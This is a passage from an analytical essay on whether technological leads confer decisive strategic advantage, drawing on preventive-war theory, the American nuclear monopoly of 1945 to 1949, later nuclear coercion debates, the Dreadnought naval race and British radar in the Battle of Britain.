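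Both sides would do better than by fighting if the leader received 0.65 units a year forever and the rival received 0.35. This would be worth 6.5 to the leader and 3.5 to the rival, which could expect at most 2 from a war now. But next year the rival would be able to take 0.7 units a year, and nobody could make it keep its promise. The leader is the declining state, which in Fearon's phrase "fears the peace it will have to accept". It would attack even if it were sure that the rival would never attack it.

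The general condition for war in this model is

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the rival's chances of winning now and later, c is the leader's cost of war, and δ is the discount factor, here 0.9. With the numbers above, the left side is 0.25 and the right side only 0.02. Even if the rival's chance rose only from 20% to 25%, the leader would attack. This makes war look too easy, because the leader pays for it once and enjoys the gains forever.

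Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, also considers a war that permanently destroys a fraction d of the benefit. If the leader is patient enough, it attacks when

Δ(1 − d) > d,

where Δ is the rise in the rival's chance of winning.

| Share of the benefit that war destroys | Shift in the chance of winning above which the leader attacks |
|---|---|
| One tenth | 11 percentage points |
| One fifth | 25 percentage points |
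| One third | 50 percentage points |
| One half | 100 percentage points |

If war would destroy half the benefit or more, no shift in power is large enough to make an attack worthwhile. Bostrom and Powell therefore agree that the prospect of a very destructive war discourages a leader from pressing its lead, and that this restraint weakens if the leader finds a less destructive way to win. Powell also shows that the danger of war arises when power shifts too far within a single period for concessions to make up for it.

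Powell points out that a state may also prefer fighting to holding back if it expects deterring its rival year after year to use more resources than removing the threat. Internal divisions can also make a state more likely to fight. He describes a case in which domestic factions that cannot trust each other to share power end up in a foreign war that a united state would have avoided. Mistrust has the opposite effect among Bostrom's hundred conspirators, where it keeps the peace.

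History partly supports the theory. Fearon quotes the historian A.J.P. Taylor, who thought that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon concludes that German leaders' fear of Russia's growing military power made them more willing to risk a war in 1914 but was probably not enough to cause one. Monteiro and Debs (2018) object in *An Economic Theory of War* that a rising state should keep the peace and wait according to Fearon's and Powell's models, yet Germany and Japan, which they describe as weak and rising, went to war in the Second World War.

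Fearon also suggests that a rising state may avoid an attack by giving up some of its new strength. Under the old European custom of compensation, a state that gained territory would sometimes let its rivals make matching gains, and he interprets the custom as an example of this.

When the leader in a technology race is extending its lead, its rivals are the declining side. They will have to accept worse terms later, so they have the motive for preventive war. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a race for artificial superintelligence and finds a significant risk of war before any state develops it. A leader may therefore have to fear an attack while its lead is growing, and may be tempted to attack its rivals when they start to catch up.

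### Whether willingness belongs in the definition

pimpale's definition of a decisive strategic advantage requires "plausible political will", which the more common definition, as in the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, leaves out. pimpale adds this requirement because many actors dislike risk or have moral or political constraints. A weapon hardly seems decisive if its owner would never use it, even in retaliation.

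A state's willingness to attack can change much faster than its technology. Suppose two states have the same weapon, which is certain to work, but one has a government that would never use it. On pimpale's definition, only the other state has a decisive advantage, though an election could reverse this without changing either arsenal. A leader may also become willing to attack without any change in its values, as Fearon's declining state does when its lead begins to fade. Its rivals would therefore be unwise to assume that it will always hold back.

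Threats raise another problem. pimpale distinguishes between public capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, which remain useful after their owner reveals them, and covert ones, such as a secret drone swarm, which rivals could neutralise if they knew about it. Public capabilities can win obedience without being used if rivals believe the threat. A leader may therefore succeed by bluffing, or may have to prove that it will carry out a threat it fully intends to carry out. What rivals believe matters more than what the leader would do. The word "plausible" may allow for this, but pimpale does not specify who has to find the leader's will plausible. The proposal works better for covert capabilities, because their owner cannot use them as a threat and gains nothing from them unless it is prepared to act.

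pimpale's definition also draws attention to a real difficulty in separating ability from will. If a government ordered an attack and its officers refused, the state would lack part of the *ability* to dominate, whatever its leaders wanted. Bostrom treats internal coordination as a reason for not using an advantage, but a severe enough coordination problem is a reason to doubt that the group has one.

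Historians need a definition of decisive strategic advantage that doesn't include willingness to use it, so that they can ask why some leaders held back. Anyone judging a present threat needs to know both what an actor could do and what it would be willing to do, and can investigate the two separately.

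## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

The American monopoly on nuclear weapons is the best-documented case of a state with a possibly decisive weapon. Historians can compare what the United States was able to do with what its leaders believed and wanted. The monopoly lasted just over four years, from the first atomic test, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945, to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. American aircraft picked up radioactive dust from the Soviet explosion a few days later, and President Harry Truman told the public about the test on 23 September.

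Whether the United States could have dominated the world in those four years depends on how many bombs it had, how many it could have dropped, and what the Soviet Union could have done afterwards.

### Bombs, aircraft and crews

The stockpile was a closely guarded secret at the time. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official figures. The aircraft in the table below are bombers modified to carry atomic bombs.

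| Year | Bombs | Aircraft able to carry them |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | Up to 46 |
| 1946 | 9 | 23, late in the year |
| 1947 | 13 | 22 |
| 1948 | 50 | About 30, in the middle of the year |
| 1949 | 170 | More than 120, in January |

The 1947 aircraft figure comes from *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle, 2026), an essay on the early Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for atomic bombing. The 1949 figure comes from Weapons and Warfare, a military history blog.

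Some reference works give higher bomb counts. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons* lists 6, 11, 32, 110 and 235 for the same five years. The official series is probably better, since NNSA, the agency now in charge of the stockpile, still refers readers to the 1993 release for the early years. In both series, most of the growth comes in the last two years. Many scientists and technicians left the Los Alamos laboratory after the war, and bomb production nearly stopped. Tests in 1948 proved new designs that needed less uranium and plutonium for each bomb.

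The United States also could not use its stockpiled bombs quickly. Specialists had to assemble each one shortly before use, and in late 1947 only two teams could do it. Air force officers estimated that a forward base would need sixty hours to assemble and load its first bomb, and more than a day for each one after that. At that pace, loading all thirteen bombs at one base would have taken over two weeks. The civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the bombs, and the air force could get them only on the president's order.

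The bombers were not ready either. The B-29 could not reach some Soviet targets and return, and Battle writes that air force leaders quietly accepted that some crews would have to fly one-way missions. The runways in Britain and Egypt that the war plans relied on were mostly too short or too weak. Target folders were out of date, and the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949. Even in 1949, only 44% of the Strategic Air Command's aircraft were ready for combat.

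Few atomic war planners knew how small the stockpile was. In September 1945, air planners estimated that the country needed at least 123 bombs and ideally 466. General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, replied that this was excessive. The stockpile did not reach even the lower number until 1949. Broiler, a 1947 war plan, assumed that at least a hundred bombs would be available, about twice as many as existed in June 1948. Truman did not receive a formal account of the shortage until April 1947.

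### What an atomic offensive would have achieved

In October 1948, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, what their planned atomic offensive would do to the Soviet Union. They gave the question to a committee of six officers, two each from the army, navy and air force. The committee reported in May 1949, three months before the Soviet test.

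The war plan at the time, Trojan, called for 147 atomic bombs on seventy cities by Battle's count, and the air force expected to drop them in about thirty days. *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort* (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, 1949) estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people, injure another four million, and temporarily cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent, and that oil refining would suffer most.

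The committee did not expect the attack to make the Soviet government surrender or to seriously weaken its control over the population. It expected most Soviet citizens to resent the United States more and fight harder. It also thought the Soviet army could still advance quickly into parts of Western Europe, the Middle East and the Far East, and would run short of fuel and equipment only later. The Soviet Union had won the war against Germany despite losing roughly ten times as many people as the committee expected it to lose in the atomic offensive.

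These estimates were also optimistic, because the terms of Forrestal's question meant the committee had to assume that every bomb would reach its target. In early 1950 a separate group of Pentagon analysts studied the next war plan. According to Battle, they expected Soviet defences to destroy about a third of the bombers at night or half of them by day. If damage fell in the same proportion, the loss to Soviet industry would be 20 to 27 percent at night and 15 to 20 percent by day. This adjustment is crude because commanders would have sent more aircraft against the most valuable targets.

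Harmon and his fellow officers called the bomb the only means of quickly doing serious damage to the Soviet war effort, and thought the advantages of using it early would be "transcending". They meant early in a war that the Soviet Union had started and that the United States would also have to fight with armies and fleets. Nobody asked them what a surprise attack in peacetime would achieve.

### Whether the lead was decisive

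Those who think a four-year nuclear lead was decisive can concede most of this and still argue that the small stockpile of 1946 or 1947 matters little. The Soviet Union had no atomic bombs and almost no means of attacking American cities, so the United States could have kept building bombs and dropping them for as long as it took. It had 299 bombs in 1950 and 438 in 1951, and it could have built more in wartime. On this view, a few hundred bombs on Soviet laboratories, power stations and factories might have prevented a Soviet bomb indefinitely.

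The early bombs were too few, and too hard to deliver, to stop the Soviet Union from seizing much of Western Europe in retaliation. By Battle's count, there were 175 Soviet and 75 Eastern European divisions in 1948, against fewer than 20 Western ones. Many of the Soviet divisions were far below full strength, but American planners still expected to retreat to the Rhine at the start of a war. To destroy the Soviet nuclear programme from the air, the Americans would also have needed to know where its facilities were, and they mostly didn't.

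The planners also did not know how bombing could give the United States control of the Soviet Union. Bombing might weaken a hostile government, but it would not replace it. In the summer of 1948, the State Department's planning staff under George Kennan could not see how the United States and its allies could invade and occupy Russia or demand its unconditional surrender.

The reply is more convincing for the years of the monopoly itself. The United States could probably have won a war that began in 1949, but only after several years in which the Soviet Union occupied Western Europe and the United States then bombed it. That is a large military advantage, but much smaller than that of Bostrom's imaginary country, which can disarm everyone else at the press of a button. The argument for a decisive lead depends on bombs that the United States built later. The monopoly would have ended with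 thirteen American bombs if the Soviet test had come in mid-1947, and with more than a thousand if it had come in 1953.

### Trading the lead for international control

The United States made one serious attempt to exchange its monopoly for international control. In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who later chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, published a plan. Its advisers, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, thought that inspectors could never reliably police national nuclear programmes, because the same plants can produce fuel for power stations and explosive for bombs. They proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines, run the dangerous plants, and spread those plants among many countries. A state that wanted bombs would have to seize the plants on its territory, and other states would see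 this and have perhaps a year to respond.

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. Baruch added penalties for violators and insisted that no state should be able to veto them in the Security Council. Under the plan, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and hand over what it knew once the control system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed instead that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and discuss controls separately.

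The disagreement over timing was a commitment problem of the kind Fearon describes. If the United States disarmed first, the Soviet Union could keep working on a bomb in secret. If the Soviet Union opened its territory first, the United States would learn where its factories and laboratories were, which American target planners did not know, and could still refuse to give up its bombs. Truman wrote to Baruch in July that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm. Even if the United States had given up every bomb, its engineers would have known how to build more, so the Soviet Union would have been accepting a permanent disadvantage.

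At the end of December the UN commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. It got no further, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

Better terms would probably not have succeeded. *The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017) reports that soon after Hiroshima, the scientific director of the Soviet bomb project had orders to build a bomb as fast as possible and "not count the cost". But the plan is evidence that Truman's government was willing to give up the monopoly if nobody else could have the bomb either. An authority that could enforce such a ban, with no veto, would have gone some way towards a negotiated singleton, at least for one technology.

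### Calls for an ultimatum or a preventive war

Other people wanted to use the monopoly before it ran out. Groves wrote soon after the war that if Americans were "ruthlessly realistic", they would not let any country not firmly allied with them have atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. In 1947 a board of scientists and officers that had evaluated the Bikini Atoll atomic tests proposed that Congress count preparations for an atomic attack as aggression, so that the president could strike first.

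The philosopher Bertrand Russell, later a famous campaigner for nuclear disarmament, argued between 1945 and 1948 for threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control, hoping it would give in. In a private letter of 1948, which became public in 1954, he went further, writing that a war would be worth fighting even if the Soviet army overran Western Europe first. He reasoned that a war fought while only one side had the bomb would be far less terrible than a later one between two nuclear powers. Russell sometimes denied having advocated this, but in a 1959 television interview he admitted it and said he did not repent.

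John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped found game theory, wanted to attack the Soviet Union as soon as possible. *Life* magazine's 1957 obituary quoted him as saying in 1950 that if people proposed bombing the Russians tomorrow, he would ask why not today, and if they proposed five o'clock, he would ask why not one. The quotation is second-hand, but it fits his known belief that war with the Soviets was inevitable.

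Both men reasoned that the United States should use its lead before it faded. Their conclusion depends on the premise that war was certain to come, and the Cold War ended without one. This does not prove that the risk was small, but von Neumann's argument holds only if it was close to 100%.

Supporters of preventive war spoke more openly after the Soviet test and the outbreak of the Korean War. In August 1950 the navy secretary, Francis Matthews, said in a speech in Boston that the United States should be willing to start a war to compel cooperation for peace. A few days later General Orvil Anderson, the head of the Air War College, told a reporter that he could break up Russia's "five A-bomb nests in a week" if someone gave him the order.

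The White House disowned Matthews's speech, and the air force suspended Anderson. In a radio address on 1 September 1950, Truman called preventive war a weapon of dictators, not of free democratic countries. In his memoirs he wrote that "you don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Brow writes that some senior officials wanted preventive strikes against any country that tried to build a bomb, and that the government definitively rejected the idea. The government had already concluded that it could not keep the monopoly for long.

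Truman had moral objections in private as well as in public. In July 1948, in a meeting about who should have custody of the bombs, he told his advisers that the bomb was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women, children and unarmed people. But two months later he assured Forrestal that he would order an atomic attack if he had to. In January 1952, frustrated by the stalemate in Korea, he wrote a private note imagining a ten-day ultimatum to Moscow with the threat of all-out war, though he never sent one.

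### American superiority after 1949

The Soviet test ended the monopoly but did little to narrow the gap in weapons. *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, a table from the Indian disarmament coalition CNDP, lists 5 Soviet bombs in 1950, 50 in 1952 and 120 in 1953. By the official count, the United States had 1,169 in 1953. It also had far better bombers and bases within reach of the Soviet Union. In *Embracing the Bomb* (1997), a thesis on air force officers' views on the ethics of nuclear weapons, Cillessen considers the American air force still by far the most powerful nuclear force in the mid-1950s.

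The title of historian Marc Trachtenberg's "A 'Wasting Asset'" (1988–89) refers to a nuclear advantage that American officials knew would not last. Trachtenberg found that talk of preventive war was surprisingly common among these officials from 1945 until late 1954, and that they were more willing to take risks when the military balance favoured the United States. In late 1950, when China entered the Korean War, they thought the United States was too weak for a general war and avoided widening the conflict. By 1953 a huge rearmament programme had changed the balance, and the new Eisenhower administration was much more willing to extend the war in Korea and to use nuclear weapons there.

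Eisenhower took the question of preventive war seriously. In September 1953, a month after the Soviet Union tested a device that used fusion, he wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, about the cost of an endless arms race. He wondered whether their duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the most favourable moment. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs raised the possibility of deliberately provoking a war before the Soviet Union had a large stock of hydrogen bombs. General Matthew Ridgway, the head of the army, objected that this would violate the country's founding principles.

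Eisenhower decided against preventive war. In August 1954 he told reporters that he would not even listen seriously to anyone who proposed one, and by the end of the year official policy ruled it out. He had given senior officers one of his reasons in June. He asked what they would do with a victory, even if they were certain of destroying the main Soviet cities within a day. Everything from the Elbe to Vladivostok, he said, would be ruined and starving, with no government.

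### Why the United States held back in 1946, 1949 and 1953

A state may not use its lead because it is too weak, because it has motives other than power, or because its leaders misjudge the situation and are divided. Archival evidence suggests that a different combination of these reasons applied at each point during the American monopoly.

In 1946 the United States had nine bombs, some of them unassembled, and 23 aircraft to carry them, and it was bringing its army home as fast as it could. These forces were too weak to defeat the Soviet Union, which is enough to explain why the United States did not attack. Misjudgement also played a part. Groves expected the Soviet Union to need as long as twenty years to build a bomb, so waiting seemed to carry little risk. If American leaders had known they had three years left, they might have built more bombs sooner, and their advantage in 1949 would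 have been larger.

By 1949 the United States had enough bombs to do terrible damage, but a committee of its own officers had told the government in a secret assessment not to expect a surrender. The assessment supports the view that the American lead was still not decisive. The army and navy did have some reason to be pessimistic, since they were competing with the air force for money and did not want to hear that bombing alone could win a war. But the air force had two members on the committee, and the assessment assumed that every bomb would reach its target, which favoured the air force.

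Misjudgement also mattered in 1949. That summer the CIA still thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, so nobody in Washington knew that the monopoly was in its last months. Even after the Soviet test, officials could not agree on what had changed. The intelligence branches of the State Department, army, navy and air force all dissented from the conclusions of the CIA's *Estimate of the Effects of the Soviet Possession of the Atomic Bomb* and disagreed with one another.

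There were also moral objections to attacking the Soviet Union, though it is hard to tell how much they influenced policy. In April 1950 NSC-68, a secret review of American strategy, argued against a surprise attack because it would probably not make the Soviet government surrender and because many Americans would find it repugnant. While the first reason held, the government did not have to decide whether the second would have been enough on its own.

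The evidence from 1953 is the most interesting because the practical obstacles to an attack had shrunk. The United States had about ten times as many bombs as the Soviet Union, and the Strategic Air Command was becoming an effective force. Senior people knew the lead was fading and said so. On Fearon's theory, a declining leader should attack at this point.

Fear of retaliation explains part of the restraint, because the Soviet Union could by then have done some damage, certainly in Europe and perhaps in America. The State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1952–1954, National Security Affairs* includes an evaluation, made for the National Security Council, of how much direct injury the Soviet Union could do to the United States before July 1955, a study hardly anyone would have needed a few years earlier.

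Doubt about whether an attack would succeed doesn't fully explain American restraint. When Eisenhower put his question to the officers in June 1954, he assumed that the attack would succeed and still saw no point in it because of what would come afterwards, which is the cost of control in the last section's worked example. Ridgway objected on principle. American officials grew bolder over Korea as their chances improved, as merely cautious leaders would, but they did not grow bolder about preventive war against the Soviet Union, even at the most favourable odds they were likely to get. This is fairly good evidence that by 1953 the United States was not trying to maximise its expected power.

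The United States probably came closer to a decisive advantage in the early 1950s, after its nuclear monopoly had ended, than at any point during the monopoly. The usual question of why America did not conquer the world while it alone had the bomb is therefore partly about the wrong years.

### Superiority as a bargaining tool

A state with more nuclear weapons might still get its way through threats. Matthew Kroenig, a political scientist, defends this view in *The Logic of American Nuclear Strategy* (2018). He accepts that nuclear crises are contests in risk-taking, and that the side willing to run the greater risk of war tends to win. He adds that a state which would suffer less in a nuclear war can accept more risk.

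Suppose the issue in a crisis is worth 10 units to each side, and a nuclear war would do 100 units of damage to the stronger side and 500 to the weaker. The stronger side should stand firm as long as the chance of war is below 10%, because 0.1 × 100 = 10. The weaker side should give in once the chance is above 2%. If the damage would be 5,000 and 5,500 units, the two limits are 0.2% and 0.18%, and superiority hardly matters. Much of the dispute is about which pair of damage figures is more realistic.

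Preble and Ruiz (2026) favour the second pair in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn't Matter*, a report for the Stimson Center. They examine four crises that defenders of superiority often cite: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Chinese-Soviet border conflict of 1969, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 and the Kargil conflict between India and Pakistan in 1999. They conclude that the leaders involved found superiority irrelevant at best, and at worst a source of dangerous pressure.

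Preble and Ruiz's main example is the Cuban missile crisis. The United States had about eight times as many warheads as the Soviet Union in 1962, by the CNDP count. But when President John Kennedy and his advisers discussed whether the missiles in Cuba changed the balance, he asked what difference it made, since the Soviet Union already had "enough to blow us up now anyway". He ended the crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove American missiles from Turkey. Preble and Ruiz argue that because his officials hid the trade for years, later governments wrongly concluded that firmness alone had worked.

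Kroenig can answer that the bargain still favoured the stronger side. The Soviet Union publicly withdrew new missiles, while the United States gave up obsolete ones and promised not to invade Cuba. Some of Kennedy's advisers also thought the nuclear balance mattered. Secretary of State Dean Rusk remarked that Americans did not live in fear of Soviet nuclear weapons to the extent that Khrushchev had to fear American ones. Kennedy's recorded doubts show that superiority did not make him feel safe, but they are much weaker evidence about why Khrushchev backed down.

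The statistical evidence is mixed. In a 2013 article, Kroenig studied 52 pairings of nuclear-armed states in crises and found that the side with the larger arsenal was more likely to prevail. Preble and Ruiz rely on work by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann on attempts to coerce another state into changing its behaviour. States with nuclear weapons succeeded 16% of the time against opponents without them, while states without nuclear weapons succeeded 33% of the time. These results are compatible, because many of Kroenig's crises involved a state defending what it already had, which is easier than forcing a change. Nuclear powers may also make more ambitious demands, so their lower success rate does not show that nuclear weapons weaken a threat.

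Preble and Ruiz also repeat an objection from Sechser that seems too strong. He argues that if both sides know the nuclear balance, the weaker should concede at once and there should be no crisis, and that if they don't know it, the balance cannot affect their decisions. But two states can know each other's arsenals well while each is still unsure how much the other cares about Cuba or Berlin.

Governments have behaved as if nuclear superiority were worth having. *Rethinking the Bomb*, an article on nuclear weapons in American strategy, points out that the United States went on seeking superiority long after its monopoly ended. It reluctantly accepted rough numerical parity around 1970, but kept spending heavily on more accurate missiles and on ways to track Soviet submarines. This is hard to reconcile with some scholars' view that a state needs only a small force able to survive an attack.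 It shows that American leaders valued superiority, though the spending may have been wasted.

The monopoly years are a hard test for Kroenig's argument, because the Soviet Union could not yet threaten American cities. If a nuclear advantage gave reliable bargaining power, it should have done so between 1945 and 1949. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his "hip pocket" if the Soviets did not stop stalling. He seems to have been half joking, and the conference ended without agreement. Truman later claimed to have forced Soviet troops out of Iran in 1946 with an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. The Soviet Union tightened its control over Eastern Europe, and in June 1948 it blockaded West Berlin.

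Truman responded to the Berlin blockade by sending B-29s to Britain, in what looked like a nuclear threat. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Making the H-Bomb*, they were not nuclear bombers. The Soviet Union lifted the blockade in May 1949, after American and British aircraft had supplied the city for almost a year, and the airlift explains this more simply than the bombers do. The nuclear monopoly did not deter Soviet leaders from blockading the city, perhaps because they guessed how few bombs the Americans had or doubted that Truman would use them over Berlin.

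The American monopoly may have persuaded the Soviets not to go further. Winston Churchill said in March 1949 that only the American bomb had kept Europe from becoming communist and London from being bombarded. Nobody can prove this, because there is no good evidence that Stalin planned to invade Western Europe. Brow describes a more modest benefit. Because the bomb offset the Soviet army, the United States could send most of its soldiers home and return its factories to civilian work while still feeling secure enough to stay involved in Europe.

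## Battleships, radar and stealth aircraft

An atomic attack would have been so destructive that this alone could have deterred the leading state from launching one. Battleships, radar and stealth aircraft were more ordinary military technologies. States used all three in war, so they show more directly how much a lead helps and how rivals get around it.

### HMS Dreadnought

In 1905 Britain had roughly three times as many battleships as Germany. Most of them carried four heavy guns and a mixture of smaller ones, and typically reached 15 to 18 knots. HMS *Dreadnought*, which joined the Royal Navy in December 1906, could reach 21 knots and had ten heavy guns of a single size. Eight of them could fire to the same side, which, according to the hobbyist website Naval Gazing, gave the ship as much long-range firepower as almost any two others.

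Britain had the most to lose from the new design, because it owned most of the ships that *Dreadnought* made obsolete. In ships of the new type, Britain led by only one to none, so a rival could restart the race almost level. An article in Military Strategy Magazine uses the term "Dreadnought effect" for the idea that an innovation may do the most harm to the dominant weapons of the state that introduces it.

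The British lead did shrink. History Learning's *The Naval Race 1906 to 1914* (2025) gives yearly figures for the new battleships and for battle cruisers, which had similar guns but thinner armour and more speed. The figures seem to go by date of launch, usually a year or more before a ship was ready to fight. Added up, they give these totals:

| End of year | British ships | German ships | British ships per German ship |
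|---|---|---|---|
| 1907 | 7 | 0 | – |
| 1908 | 9 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 1910 | 16 | 10 | 1.6 |
| 1912 | 27 | 18 | 1.5 |
| 1914 | 38 | 24 | 1.6 |

Britain's lead shrank from 3:1 to about 3:2, but the older ships kept some value. If Britain still had 45 of them in 1914 and Germany 15, and each was worth half a dreadnought, the British lead would have been 1.9:1.

For decades the Royal Navy had avoided this danger by letting others innovate first. Ross (2010), in *Four Lessons That the U.S. Navy Must Learn from the Dreadnought Revolution*, describes a deliberate policy of conservative design. When a rival tried something useful, the navy studied it and built its own version faster than the inventor could. Britain could wait because it had by far the largest shipbuilding industry. In the late nineteenth century, British-built or British-owned ships carried 80 to 90 percent of ocean trade. Like the withholding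 in Blanken and Lepore's model, the policy gave rivals little to copy, but the navy was mostly declining to develop new technology rather than hiding it.

Admiral John Fisher, who became the navy's professional head in 1904, stopped waiting for rivals to introduce new designs but still relied on outbuilding them. Portsmouth dockyard finished *Dreadnought* in a record 14 months, which Fisher meant as a warning that Britain could outbuild anyone who copied the ship. The record overstates how fast the dockyard could normally build. According to The National Interest's *The First Real Battleship*, Fisher stockpiled material before the design was final and delayed all other construction, so two battleships of the older type did not enter service until 1908.

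Waiting had also become riskier. According to the First World War encyclopaedia 1914-1918-online, British naval leaders knew of American, Italian and Japanese plans for battleships with only big guns. Japan began building one, the *Satsuma*, five months before Britain began *Dreadnought*, but finished it with guns of mixed sizes because it didn't have enough heavy ones. German designers had been working on their own class since March 1904. If Britain had waited, its old fleet would probably have lost its value anyway, and another navy would have had the first dreadnoughts.

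Historians disagree about what Fisher wanted. Arthur Marder, writing in the 1960s, thought Fisher was preparing to fight Germany. Later historians, especially Jon Sumida and Nicholas Lambert, emphasise a shortage of money and the threat that fast French and Russian cruisers posed to British trade. On their account, which Ross largely accepts, Fisher expected torpedoes to drive battleships out of coastal waters, and he wanted cheap submarines to guard Britain and squadrons of battle cruisers to guard the empire.

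Ross thinks Fisher's one concrete mistake was to offer a sceptical Admiralty a better battleship alongside the battle cruiser, because the Admiralty chose the familiar option. Germany had few overseas bases and might have struggled to answer a fleet of battle cruisers. But those ships needed to hit an enemy from beyond the range of its guns, and the navy did not work out how to do this in time.

Germany responded more slowly than its later totals suggest. According to the dates in Weapons and Warfare, its first dreadnought, the *Nassau*, took 26 months to build and entered service on 1 October 1909. Britain therefore led by 34 months, measured by when each country's first dreadnought entered service, or by 21 months, measured by when construction began.

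Bigger ships also forced Germany to enlarge the Kiel Canal, its warships' shortcut between the Baltic and the North Sea. *Lessons of the Dreadnought* (2006) points out that in theory this should have made the race too expensive for Germany to join. Germany paid for the work anyway and finished it in June 1914.

The race then became a contest of budgets. Germany planned three large ships a year in 1906 and raised this to four in 1908 (Bönker, 2015, *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*). The British public responded with the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait". Winston Churchill, then a minister who wanted more money for welfare, joked that the Admiralty had asked for six ships, the economists had offered four, and the government had compromised on eight (The Japan Times, 2025). Britain paid for the eight ships with new taxes, while the German government had increasing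 trouble raising money.

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who planned the German fleet, wanted two capital ships for every three British ones, enough for a fighting chance in the North Sea. By the launch figures above, Germany had exactly that ratio in 1912. Over the next two years, Britain launched eleven more ships and Germany six. Counting ships still under construction, Britain entered the war with 45 and Germany with 26. Bönker considers the race "decided almost as soon as it started", though German naval leaders would not admit it.

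Britain did not try to crush Germany while only Britain had dreadnoughts. Fisher reportedly suggested to King Edward VII a surprise attack on the German fleet in harbour, but the king thought the idea mad. Britain's older ships could already beat the German fleet, and no navy could have occupied Germany. During the First World War, Britain's larger fleet let it blockade German trade. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 37 British dreadnoughts and battle cruisers met 21 German ones, according to Abbatiello's *Dreadnought, HMS*. The German fleet escaped but never broke the blockade.

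This was control of one sea, and defeating Germany also took four years of fighting on land. Britain owed that control much more to its shipyards and taxes than to having built the first dreadnought. Fisher's 34 months mainly gave Britain a head start in replacing a fleet that would soon have been obsolete anyway.

### Radar and the Battle of Britain

A radar set sends out radio waves and picks up the echoes from distant objects. The early science was German. Heinrich Hertz discovered in the 1880s that objects reflect radio waves, and in 1904 Christian Hülsmeyer demonstrated a device for preventing ship collisions. Shipping lines were impressed, but none of them bought it. In the late 1930s German sets were still more accurate and more rugged than British ones.

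British radar grew out of an investigation into a death ray. In early 1935 the radio researcher Robert Watson Watt studied whether radio waves could disable aircraft, for an air defence committee chaired by the chemist Henry Tizard. This would have taken far too much power. But his staff remembered that Post Office engineers had once picked up an unexpected echo from an aeroplane, and his colleague Arnold Wilkins wrote a proposal for detecting bombers this way. They tested the idea successfully within the month. By September 1939 Britain had a line of 18 radar stations, called Chain Home, from the English Channel to the Scottish border.

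The stations were of little use unless the fighters could find the bombers. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Technological Innovation During Protracted War* (2015) traces the solution to trials that began at Biggin Hill airfield in August 1936. The air force expected the trials to last a few months, but its procedures for sorting contradictory reports and guiding pilots worked so badly that they went on for two years. Scientists took part throughout because Air Marshal Hugh Dowding, the head of Fighter Command, insisted on it.

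The result became known as the Dowding system. Radar stations sent their readings by landline to a central filter room, where staff reconciled them and worked out the position, height and size of each raid. Controllers then plotted the raid, chose which squadrons to send up, and directed the pilots by radio. A reading could pass from the coast through headquarters to the local fighter stations in as little as four minutes. Dowding could therefore keep his fighters on the ground until a raid came, instead of wearing out pilots on constant patrols.

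Germany had nothing similar. Its navy developed an excellent air-warning radar and hid it from the air force until July 1938. When Hermann Göring, the head of the air force, complained, the navy told him to invent his own. He bought some sets anyway, but his officers connected them to the slow telephone network that ground observers already used, and each district ran its own defence. Brow thinks this was mainly because German leaders were planning to attack and gave little thought to defence, whereas the British had feared bombers since the raids of the First World War.

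German intelligence also missed what the British had done. In the summer of 1939 a German airship flew near the British coast to listen for radar signals. Brow gives two accounts of why this failed. In one, the airship's receivers were set for the short wavelengths of German radar. In the other, the Germans picked up the British signals, but the general in charge could not believe that anyone would use a wavelength as long as 12 metres. In July 1940 a German air force survey of British strength left out the radar network. German aircraft bombed some of the stations in August, so the Germans knew about the masts. But quick repairs convinced Göring that the attacks weren't working, and he stopped them.

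The main German assault began on 13 August 1940. Radar gave Britain ample warning and frequent chances to ambush the attackers. After meeting unexpectedly strong resistance on 15 September, Germany postponed its invasion indefinitely. Britain achieved this with far fewer resources than Germany. On a standard index that combines population, soldiers, military spending, steel and energy, Germany had about 17% of the world's capacity for war in 1940 and Britain about 9%. All the radar equipment Britain had installed by the end of 1940 cost about £10 million, the price of one battleship.

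But the Dowding system was not enough on its own. German attacks on British airfields were working, and the Office of the Secretary of Defense study suggests they might have defeated the Royal Air Force if Germany had not switched to bombing London on 7 September. The switch gave the airfields time to recover.

Germany then got around the system simply by bombing at night. Controllers could guide a fighter to within a few miles of a bomber, but the pilot could not see it in the dark. During a raid on Birmingham in November 1940, Britain had 100 aircraft in the air, but the only German loss was an accident. In January 1941, British fighters flew 198 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) for each bomber they shot down. New radar sets, some inland and some on the fighters, later cut this to 47.

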